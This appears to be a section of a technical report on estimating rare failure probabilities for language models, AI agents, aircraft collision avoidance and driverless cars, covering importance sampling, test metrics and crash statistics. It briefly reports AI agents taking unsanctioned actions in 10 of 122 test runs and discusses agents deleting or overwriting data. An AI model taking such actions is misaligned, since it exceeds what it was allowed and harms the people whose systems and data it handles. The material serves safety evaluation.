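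They still cancel from the importance weight if a tester changes only the model. With π_q as the altered model's policy, the weight is

w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) / π_q(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

But the altered model has to receive responses to its own actions, and a log of old runs doesn't show what a server would have returned to a command that no one sent. The tester therefore needs an environment that can be reset and run again. It should also be an isolated copy, because a model trained to delete data should not have access to a live database. If the copy's tools respond differently from the real ones, the estimate applies to the copy and may be wrong for the real system.

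Agents' runs are also long, so small mismatches compound. A second moment of 1.001 per token grows to about 10⁴³ over 100,000 independent tokens. The estimates of very small probabilities below are all for text without tools, and most are for short text.

### Random prompts and fixed replies

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed an earlier version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Their model always picks its most likely token, so only the prompt is random. They estimate how often a random prompt makes the model's next token a particular rare one. The result is a share of prompts, unlike the formula above, which measures a share of the outputs from a single prompt.

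*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which uses small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random prompt. The reference probabilities come from about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in a sample of that size, so its reference probability has a relative error of nearly 50%.

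Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that produced the target token, so it estimated a probability of zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods works with activations, the numbers that a model computes internally. It divides each prompt's activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so n prompts give n² combinations. This method assumes that the parts are independent, and it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to activations. Its estimates were closer to the true probabilities on average but more scattered from token to token.

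The best method depended on how they measured error. Three common measures treat the same mistakes very differently:

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| A tenth of the truth | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Ten times the truth | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |

The Itakura–Saito loss is μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1, where μ is the true probability and μ̂ is the estimate. It penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and the method that overestimates scored better on it. When Parulekar and Liu counted errors in both directions about equally, their own method scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. They propose an adjustable loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets a tester specify how much worse an underestimate is.

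In a safety test, overestimating a probability is usually less harmful than underestimating it. But a method that tends to overestimate doesn't provide an upper limit, because it could still underestimate the next probability.

Squared relative error is the most misleading of the three for rare failures, because a method that always estimates zero never scores worse than 1. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem with a token whose probability was about 10⁻¹⁰. Their estimates for this token were the worst of those they compared and mostly too low, yet its squared relative error improved the most over plain sampling. They switched to measuring error in powers of ten, and report the level that 95% of repeated estimates stay within.

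### Harmful replies to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study how a model's replies to a fixed prompt vary. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email, without trying to trick the models into answering. For each request, they generated one reply by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 replies at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

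| Model | Harmful most-likely reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of these models would look nearly perfect in a test that used one reply per request. Such a test could also lead to the wrong ranking, because the order of the Llama-3.1 and Qwen models changed after about 1,000 replies per request.

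Even rare mistakes by the judge matter at this level. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies. A model that never answered harmfully could then look about as bad as Qwen2.5-7B in the right-hand column. Before trusting a small estimated probability, a reader would want evidence that the judge's false alarms are much rarer than that, or would want people to read the flagged replies.

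Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 replies every time. They take the average difference between a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful replies more common. To keep the altered model close to the original, they mix the two models' probabilities at each token and switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, each token has the same probability under both models, so it doesn't change the reply's importance weight. This limits how far the weights can spread in a long reply.

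The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴. However, comparison with plain sampling is a weak check for probabilities this small. If a request has a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing a harmful reply, a reference sample of 10,000 replies contains one harmful reply on average and none 37% of the time. Agreement with such a sample shows only that the estimate is roughly the right size.

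Small changes in the wording of a request could also shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, even when they weren't meant to get around the model's safety training. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be of little use for predicting the probability for another prompt with the same meaning.

### Probabilities down to one in a billion

In September 2026 Yang and colleagues reported estimates for much rarer events. They tested 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular token within the next 10 to 50 tokens. The rarest events had probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

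Their method, Iterative Unalignment, retrains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. It repeats the following steps, 300 times in the main tests:

1. The altered copy writes a batch of 128 texts.
2. A training signal rewards changes that should make the event more likely. For a target token, the signal is the average log-probability that the copy gives that token at each position.
3. A penalty discourages the copy from moving away from the original model's next-token probabilities. The program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

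After training, the copy stays fixed and generates new texts, which the tester weights by their exact probabilities under the two models. The training signal does not require the event to occur, which is an advantage over steering with examples, because examples of such rare events are hard to find.

The reference values come from conditional Monte Carlo. As the original model generates a text, the program adds up the probabilities the model gives the target token at each position, stopping once the token appears. If that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 positions, the text contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ even though the token never appears. The same text contributes to the reference for every other token in the vocabulary. With 1,024,000 texts, the relative standard error was 0.74% for GPT-2's rarest token (probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁹) and 1.3% for Gemma-2's (1.1 × 10⁻⁹). These references are much better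 than any available for the truck or the F-16.

The table shows how many ten-token texts were needed with GPT-2 for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total computing time, including training. A value below 1 means plain sampling took less time.

| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Retrained copy | Gain in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
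| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| One rare token (average of ten) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |

For the single tokens, plain sampling would take about four and a half days on one processor, and the new method would take about four minutes, nearly all of it training. The average gain stayed above 800 at every text length and accuracy level reported for GPT-2 tokens in this range. For common events, the training is a waste of time. Requiring three words in any order is harder than requiring them in a fixed order, because the copy has to make every order more likely by a similar amount.

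Plain sampling needs about 3/μ texts to meet the loose standard of a factor of ten, compared with 100/μ for a relative error of 10%. The new method's advantage shrinks as the standard gets stricter but remains large.

With 128 texts after training, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2 tokens rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 15 (1.2 powers of ten) of the true probability, averaged over the tokens. If the true probability is 1 in 100 million, 95% of estimates would fall between 1 in 1.5 billion and 1 in 7 million. That is very accurate for so few texts, but an error of this size could easily be the difference between a company expecting one failure a week and expecting one every few months. Errors were larger on Gemma-2, whose vocabulary is about five times as big.

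### From rare words to real harms

Yang and colleagues chose harmless events, such as the appearance of "ThumbnailImage" in a short continuation of "Once upon a time", because they can check their estimates against reliable reference probabilities. They acknowledge that realistic failures lack such references. These events also make the problem easier because the judge can tell without error whether a token is present, and the training signal corresponds directly to the event.

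An agent can destroy important data in many ways, but a natural training signal for this failure is the probability of a delete command. Yang and colleagues argue that such a signal can work even if many delete commands fail for lack of permission, because those runs score zero and only waste computing time. A signal that leaves out part of the failure is more dangerous. An agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it, and a copy trained only to delete might overwrite files less often than the original does. The estimate would then usually miss those losses, as it missed the drone's motor faults. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a copy to write one token and used it to estimate the probability of slightly different events. The errors grew as the events became less similar to that token.

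They also tested a profanity filter that adds up a score for each word. This is closer to a real safety test, but the filter ignores what the words mean together, and the probabilities were much higher, between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ for the strictest threshold. The evidence at 10⁻⁹ therefore comes only from tests for single words in texts of at most 50 tokens, written by models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

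### Sampling without a retrained model

Other methods avoid training a proposal. Dorman and colleagues give each text a score and sample texts in proportion to their probability times an exponential function of the score, much as neural bridge sampling does for disturbances. The program changes a text by cutting it off at a random point, having the model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result. They use this method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

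Yang and colleagues tried this method on five GPT-2 tokens, with 128,000 texts for each. It worked well for a token with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and gave a fair estimate at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and below, it never produced the token and so estimated the probability as zero. Cutting and rewriting changes a text only locally, so the chain may never reach a rare token. The chains can still pass a standard test of agreement when none of them has found the token. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival team's method and did not tune its settings for each token, so it may work at lower probabilities than their results suggest.

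*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation that is related to splitting. The original model writes many texts in parallel. At several points the program sorts the unfinished texts into groups, copies texts in the small groups and drops some in the large ones, without changing any group's total weight. For example, if 10 of 1,000 texts look alarming and each has a weight of 1/1,000, the program might copy them to make 100 texts with a weight of 1/10,000 each. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the finished texts that fail. This estimate is unbiased however the program groups the texts, but a bad grouping makes it very noisy.

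A harm score is less informative early in a text, when there is little to score. Liu and colleagues therefore group the first parts by the model's activations, which may already indicate how the text will continue, and switch to the harm score later. For one story prompt with a toxic-output probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best version of this method was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Using the harm score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient, the same problem that splitting has with a poor danger score.

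The gain of 2.16 is modest. The average of 40 estimates was 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, 4% from the reference, but the standard deviation of a single estimate was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability being estimated. The reference is also uncertain by about 28% because it rests on 13 toxic texts among about a million, so differences of a few per cent between the better methods mean very little. The steering method of Angell and colleagues would have a gain of about 0.6 on this prompt by the same calculation, although it did much better in their own tests.

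Sampling only from the original model also makes it easier to reuse samples when the definition of harm changes, an advantage that may matter more in practice. Safety teams often revise that definition, and a proposal built for the old one may hardly ever produce the newly included texts. Liu and colleagues tested this on another prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Using the old samples, their method estimated the new probability to within 15%, while the two methods that alter the model underestimated it by about 60%.

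| Method | How it reaches rare text | Smallest probabilities checked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Shifts activations | about 10⁻⁴ | Needs harmful examples |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrains a copy | about 10⁻⁹, single tokens | Needs a training signal that covers the failure |
| Dorman and colleagues | Rewrites endings | about 10⁻⁵, in Yang and colleagues' test | Can miss isolated rare texts |
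| Liu and colleagues | Copies promising beginnings | about 10⁻⁵ | Small gain, noisy estimates |

### From one prompt to millions

All the estimates in the table are for one prompt at a time. A company also needs the average over the prompts that users will send:

μ = ∑ p(x) μ(x), summed over every prompt x

where μ(x) is the failure probability for prompt x. A few bad prompts can dominate this sum. If one prompt in 100,000 leads to a harmful reply half the time, it contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 5,000 times as much as all the other prompts together if each of them has a probability of 10⁻⁹. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one of the bad ones.

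Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the failure probability of the worst prompts from less extreme ones. They estimate this probability for each prompt in a test set, measure how quickly prompts become rarer as it rises toward the highest values, and extrapolate that pattern to a much larger number of prompts. They use extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

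One of their forecasts is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They made it only where such prompts were so rare that none were expected in the test set, and the forecasts were still useful. The results depended heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A log-normal distribution fitted to all the prompts moderately underestimated the extremes, which led to a severe underestimate of how many prompts would exceed the threshold.

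Angell and colleagues use the same theory to predict average and worst-case harm on new requests from their importance sampling estimates. These estimates suit the task because a good forecast needs accurate small probabilities for each prompt. But extrapolation assumes that the worst prompts continue the trend of the less bad ones. A prompt that triggers a separate fault, such as a bug in how the software handles one file format, may not follow that trend. Users who search for weaknesses also change p(x), so a forecast based on ordinary prompts doesn't cover them.

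### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

For agents, the best-known model of failure is much simpler. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of a task, where a task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. This is the constant hazard from the robot's path. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

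S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The research organisation METR calls h the 50% time horizon, and also reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Under the constant-rate model, this 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 h. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The constant-rate model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, the constant-rate model predicts a failure rate of about 6%, while the measured rate was 20%.

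Part of any such gap could come from how METR calculates the horizons. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to successes against the logarithm of task length and reads both horizons off that curve, whereas a constant failure rate gives a slightly different shape. But with plenty of data from an agent that did fail at a constant rate, the fitted 80% horizon would be at least a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a quarter is 72 minutes here. The choice of curve therefore can't explain most of the difference, although chance might, since both horizons are estimated from a limited set of tasks.

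A more likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Both of METR's figures fit a model in which the agent can't do 16% of tasks, whatever their length, and fails the rest at a constant rate with a half-life of about 6.4 hours. They also fit a model in which every task has its own constant failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is about twice its mean. As with the faulty cameras, averaging the rates before multiplying gives the wrong curve.

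| Model | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every task | 99.8% | 94% | 50% | 3% |
| 16% of tasks impossible | 84% | 80% | 50% | 6% |
| Rates vary between tasks | 98.7% | 80% | 50% | 34% |

The entries are predicted success rates. The last two models agree at both of METR's points but differ by a factor of about five for day-long tasks. They also disagree about one-minute tasks, which would be quick to test. A third possibility is that the failure rate falls during a task, for example because the agent makes most of its mistakes while working out what to do. Distinguishing this from mixed difficulty would require running the same tasks many times. If difficulty is the cause, the agent should keep failing the same ones.

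Two horizons from one agent are weak evidence against the constant-rate model, which may still describe other agents or narrower sets of tasks fairly well. But it shouldn't be used to extrapolate to very reliable operation, because at a 99% success rate it predicts a task length of about four minutes, while the varying-rate model predicts about 45 seconds. Most of these failures are unfinished or incorrect work, so their rate isn't the rate of catastrophic runs.

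### Ten runs in 122

Some unwanted behaviour is common enough to measure by counting. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2% (exact 95% interval 4.0% to 14.6%). Ten occurrences give a relative standard error of about 30%, which is precise enough to show, without reweighting or splitting, that the behaviour wasn't extremely rare under those conditions.

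The interval assumes that the runs are independent. If the 122 runs had been in groups of about ten similar runs, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they would have provided only as much information as about 44 independent runs, and the true rate could lie well outside the interval.

The count also applies only to the tasks, permissions and safeguards in the test. Converting it to a rate for everyday use would require knowing how often such situations arise there. If they made up 1 in 1,000 of an agent's tasks, and the agent handled them as it did in the test, they would lead to an unsanctioned action in about 1 task in 12,000. The other 999 in every 1,000 tasks would add an unknown amount to that rate.

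The count also does not give a probability of catastrophe, because an unsanctioned action may do no harm. Ten cases are too few to show how often such actions are harmful. Even if all ten had been harmless, the share that cause harm could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

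## Checking the simulated distribution against flight and road data

A failure probability estimated in simulation is correct only for the distribution the simulator samples from. If the simulated sensors, drivers or weather differ from the real ones, more runs reduce the sampling error but not the error caused by this difference. Let p* be the real distribution over runs and μ* the failure probability under it.

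### How far model error can move the failure probability

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For separate outcomes it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p*, p) = ½ ∑ |p*(z) − p(z)|

If the robot's path really becomes blocked with probability 0.002 and the table gives 0.001, the distance for that step is ½ (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.001.

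To bound the error in μ, we can replace the modelled steps with real ones, one at a time. Let μₖ be the failure probability in a hybrid world where the first k steps follow p* and the rest follow p. If both worlds start in the same way, μ₀ = μ and μ_T = μ*, so the total error is a sum of T changes:

μ* − μ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₂ − μ₁) + … + (μ_T − μ_{T−1})

Two neighbouring worlds differ only in step k. Both arrive there with the same distribution of histories h, and both continue under the model afterwards. Let z be everything that happens in step k, and let V(h, z) be the model's probability of failure given h and z. Then

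μₖ − μₖ₋₁ = E*[ ∑ (p*(z | h) − p(z | h)) V(h, z) ]

where the sum is over z and E* averages over real histories. Since V lies between 0 and 1, the sum can't be larger in size than the total variation distance for that step. Adding up the steps gives

|μ* − μ| ≤ ∑ₖ E*[ TV(p*(z | h), p(z | h)) ]

A difference in the starting distributions adds one more term. The policy usually contributes nothing, because the tester runs the real software.

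This bound is useless for rare failures. With a distance of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, it allows an error of 0.1, while the robot's μ is 0.0002. The bound can't be tightened much, because if every step carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fault that the model left out, the real failure probability would be about 0.095. Guaranteeing μ to within 10⁻⁶ over 100 steps would require an average distance of 10⁻⁸ per step. By the rule of three, ruling out just one missing event with that probability per step takes 300 million observed steps.

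Other errors raise the failure probability far less. Doubling the rate of blocked paths also gives a distance of 0.001 per step, but raises the robot's failure probability by only 0.0002, because a blocked path is only slightly more likely than a clear one to end in a crash. This increase is 1/500 of what the bound allows, though it still doubles μ.

Bounding the ratio of real to simulated probabilities works better. If no outcome of a step is more than 1 + ε times as likely in reality as in the model, then no run of T steps is more than (1 + ε)ᵀ times as likely. The real failure probability μ* and the simulated one μ therefore satisfy μ* ≤ (1 + ε)ᵀ μ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, μ* is at most 10.5% higher than μ. But the condition has to hold for even the rarest outcomes, and the ratio is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any outcome that can happen in reality.

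### Errors in the tail

Suppose a sensor's error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but the model uses 0.9 metres.

| Error larger than | In modelled standard deviations | Modelled probability | Real probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 2 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 1.6 |
| 2.7 m | 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0035 | 2.6 |
| 3.6 m | 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| 4.5 m | 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
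| 5.4 m | 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 34 |

Understating the standard deviation by 10% hardly matters for common errors, but it understates the chance of a five-sigma error about twelvefold.

A mistake of this size is easy to make with a few hundred measurements. The relative standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2n), or 5% for n = 200. Five thousand measurements would reduce it to 1%, but they would almost certainly include no five-sigma error, so they couldn't show whether the errors are still Gaussian that far out. The commercial truck study avoided the estimation error by treating its standard deviations as limits that the sensors must meet, but it still assumed a Gaussian shape.

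A tester who can't measure a model's error can still find out which errors would matter by changing an assumption and recalculating μ. *Policy Validation* does this for its best strategy for avoiding an approaching aircraft. The strategy was computed assuming that the aircraft following it has a vertical acceleration of at most 1 metre per second squared. The test keeps the strategy fixed and varies the actual limit from 0 to 2. At 0.25, the strategy performs poorly from some starting points because the aircraft takes longer to reach the vertical speed it needs. Going from level flight to a climb of 5 metres per second, for example, would take 20 seconds instead of 5. At 1.25, the strategy is slightly safer than at the assumed limit.

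The same chapter describes a way to build this caution into the strategy. The designer lists several transition models p₁, p₂, … and picks the action that does best under whichever model is worst for it. In terms of risk, the recursion becomes

vₖ(s) = minₐ maxᵢ ∑ pᵢ(s′ | s, a) vₖ₋₁(s′)

This protects against every model on the list, and against nothing that the designer didn't think to include.

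### Encounter models for aircraft

Aviation has been building p(τ) from records the longest. An encounter model is a probability distribution over how two aircraft behave when they come close to each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) traces these models back to the testing of TCAS, the warning system that large airliners must now carry. Researchers updated the models for TCAS's successor, ACAS X, using nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

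The researchers first search the tracks for encounters and extract variables such as altitude and speed. They then fit two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network specifies which variables depend directly on which others and gives each one a conditional distribution. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would generate encounters that hardly ever happen. The first network gives the distribution of the starting state, p(s₁). The second gives the transition model, which describes how the variables at one step influence those at the next. Drawing once from the first network and then repeatedly from the second produces a complete encounter.

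Air traffic controllers may instruct both pilots at once, so correlated models generate the two flight paths together. For aircraft that fly by sight without a controller's help, uncorrelated models draw each path separately and then combine them.

To test a collision avoidance system, engineers simulate it on many encounters and count the near mid-air collisions. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) uses 1,000 straight-line encounters, every one of which would end in a near collision if nobody acted. The share that still does so is a conditional probability, and an absolute rate needs a second factor:

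near collisions per hour = encounters per hour × P(near collision | encounter)

When engineers compare two systems on the same encounters, the first factor cancels, so an error in it doesn't affect the comparison. Such comparisons also suit regulators, who have to decide whether a new version is safer than the old one. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) cites a 2009 MIT Lincoln Laboratory safety analysis of a TCAS upgrade that used a correlated encounter model from 2008.

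Katz and colleagues report estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow its advice. The second figure is close to 8 × 8, as if the two aircraft's protection failed independently. If one crew ignored the advice in a fifth of encounters, and this were no worse than their aircraft not having TCAS, the reduction would fall to about 26-fold. But ignoring the advice can be worse than that. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

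Nobody can check the simulated collision rate against real collisions within a reasonable time. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and they fly a little over 75 million hours a year. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than this would take about 26 years of the world's jet traffic without a collision. Engineers can much sooner check the quantities the rate depends on, such as how often aircraft come close and how quickly pilots respond. Katz and colleagues say flight tests remain essential because simulation may not capture the full complexity of real operations.

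The data also go out of date. TCAS relies on assumptions about traffic density and aircraft performance that suited the 1990s, and it now produces many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. There may be too few records of new kinds of aircraft to fit a model, so engineers have to rely on expert judgement.

### What road mileage can show

Cars crash far more often than airliners collide, so we can learn things from road records that we can't learn from flight records. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by mileage alone. There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death.

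Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 50 million of those came in the final three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so the total has almost certainly passed 275 million since.

But the record includes at least one death. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The death rate for human drivers also includes deaths that were someone else's fault, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison. A test planned to allow one death needs 435 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

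The total also pools many versions of the software. If one version had driven 50 million miles without a death, that would have shown only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes. The rates below are per million miles, and the counts in the last column are calculated from Waymo's published totals and percentages.

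| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 |

With three serious crashes, the exact 95% interval for Waymo's rate is 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. The upper end is less than a sixth of the human benchmark, so chance can't explain the difference. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and sets a case aside as "unknown" if it can't get the report.

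The benchmark is more open to dispute. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with human-driven cars of all ages mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. But in an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the gap.

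The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, independently reached a similar result in July 2026. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, but that in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

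All of this evidence comes from cars already in service. A manufacturer must drive a test distance before approving a new system, and Betschinske and colleagues examine how to shorten it. They start from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. In its example for automatic emergency braking, the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking equals the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions, calculated as yearly collisions divided by yearly distance driven. A safety factor can tighten this limit. The required test distance is then calculated from a Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. A fault that persists throughout a drive would violate that assumption.

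For more automated cars, the same calculation gives distances too long to drive in practice. The review therefore judges each proposed shortcut by whether engineers can quantify the saving, what might invalidate it, which steps of the argument are missing, and whether it works on a black box. Several are promising, but all have missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and the review finds none that can fully replace road testing.

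### Simulated traffic and real crashes

Most road traffic simulators get their nominal distribution from naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people's normal driving. A learned traffic simulator is a neural network trained on such recordings to generate the movements of every vehicle in a scene.

The recordings contain very few crashes. One widely used collection, nuScenes, has 1,000 city scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving. At 20 miles per hour, that is about 110 miles. At the institute's human crash rate, the chance of at least one crash in that distance is about 1 in 2,200. A network trained on nuScenes can learn how people usually change lanes, but it has to extrapolate to estimate crash probabilities.

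Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, try to fill this gap with records of real crashes. Their program, CrashSim, starts from an ordinary nuScenes scene. A model that interprets images and text uses US government statistics on crash types to identify a conflict that could plausibly develop there. The program then retrieves a similar crash from a small library of reconstructed ones and uses its timing and relative motion to steer a diffusion model trained on ordinary driving.

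The CrashSim paper divides the run-up to a crash into forming an intention, noticing the risk, responding to the emergency and colliding. The emergency response takes up 32% of the sequence in real crashes and 22% in CrashSim's, but only 12% when CrashSim runs without its library of real crashes. Two older methods produced hardly any emergency response, and their vehicles mostly accelerated into the collision. CrashSim's drivers are therefore more realistic than those in the older methods, but they still respond too little.

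The total variation distance between CrashSim's mix of crash types and the real one is 0.093, so about 9% of the simulated crashes would have to change category for the two to match. Without the model that interprets the scene, the distance is 0.281. These distances are only a coarse check on the failure distribution. They don't check the failure probability μ, because a simulator could reproduce the mix of crash types perfectly and still produce crashes ten times too often.

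Human crashes may also be the wrong target for a simulation of a driverless car. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but 17% of those in its human benchmark, mainly because Waymo has avoided nearly all the crashes at intersections. The total variation distance between the two distributions of crash types, using Waymo's categories, is about 0.44. Human crash records are a better guide to how the other drivers behave than to which crashes the system under test will have.

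Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the place of the driver who started the crash, the software avoided every collision, and in the other driver's place it avoided 82%. Because every case came from a crash with a human driver, the test can't reveal situations that only the software would get wrong.

A direct check of μ would use the simulator to predict the number of crashes a fleet has over a known distance, then compare the prediction with the actual count. The comparison would be precise to within about 15% for Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, and to within about 7% for the 797 contacts of any kind that Infobae reports for six months. The three serious crashes are too few for a useful test.

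Accuracy on minor crashes doesn't guarantee accuracy on serious ones. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 is serious, which would imply about ten serious crashes among Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Waymo had three, and a count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Using the human ratio to predict Waymo's serious crashes would therefore have overestimated them about threefold. For another system, the same method could underestimate them.

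### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Steering simulated traffic towards crashes can produce collisions that no driving system could avoid, which is why adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that most tests built around critical situations ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so reject systems unfairly. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If a simulated driver cuts in and stops instantly 10 metres ahead, with no room to steer around, the car will crash whatever its software does.

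They also describe the opposite mistake, using a test that is too easy to be informative. A car that drives through a green light might be driving well, or it might be ignoring traffic lights.

In experiments on eight openly available driving programs, most of the programs could pass a hard test and then fail an easier version of it. A search limited to the most extreme situations may therefore miss failures in milder ones, which are likely to be more common on the road.

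Importance weights address the first complaint, at least in principle. Suppose a search produces 1,000 crashes, of which 990 involve an absurd swerve with a weight of 10⁻¹² and ten involve a late reaction with a weight of 10⁻⁷. The swerves make up 99% of the crashes but only about 0.1% of the estimated failure probability. Unavoidable crashes that occur in reality keep their proper share of the estimate, because μ includes crashes regardless of blame. An engineer looking for faults to repair can set the unavoidable crashes aside afterward.

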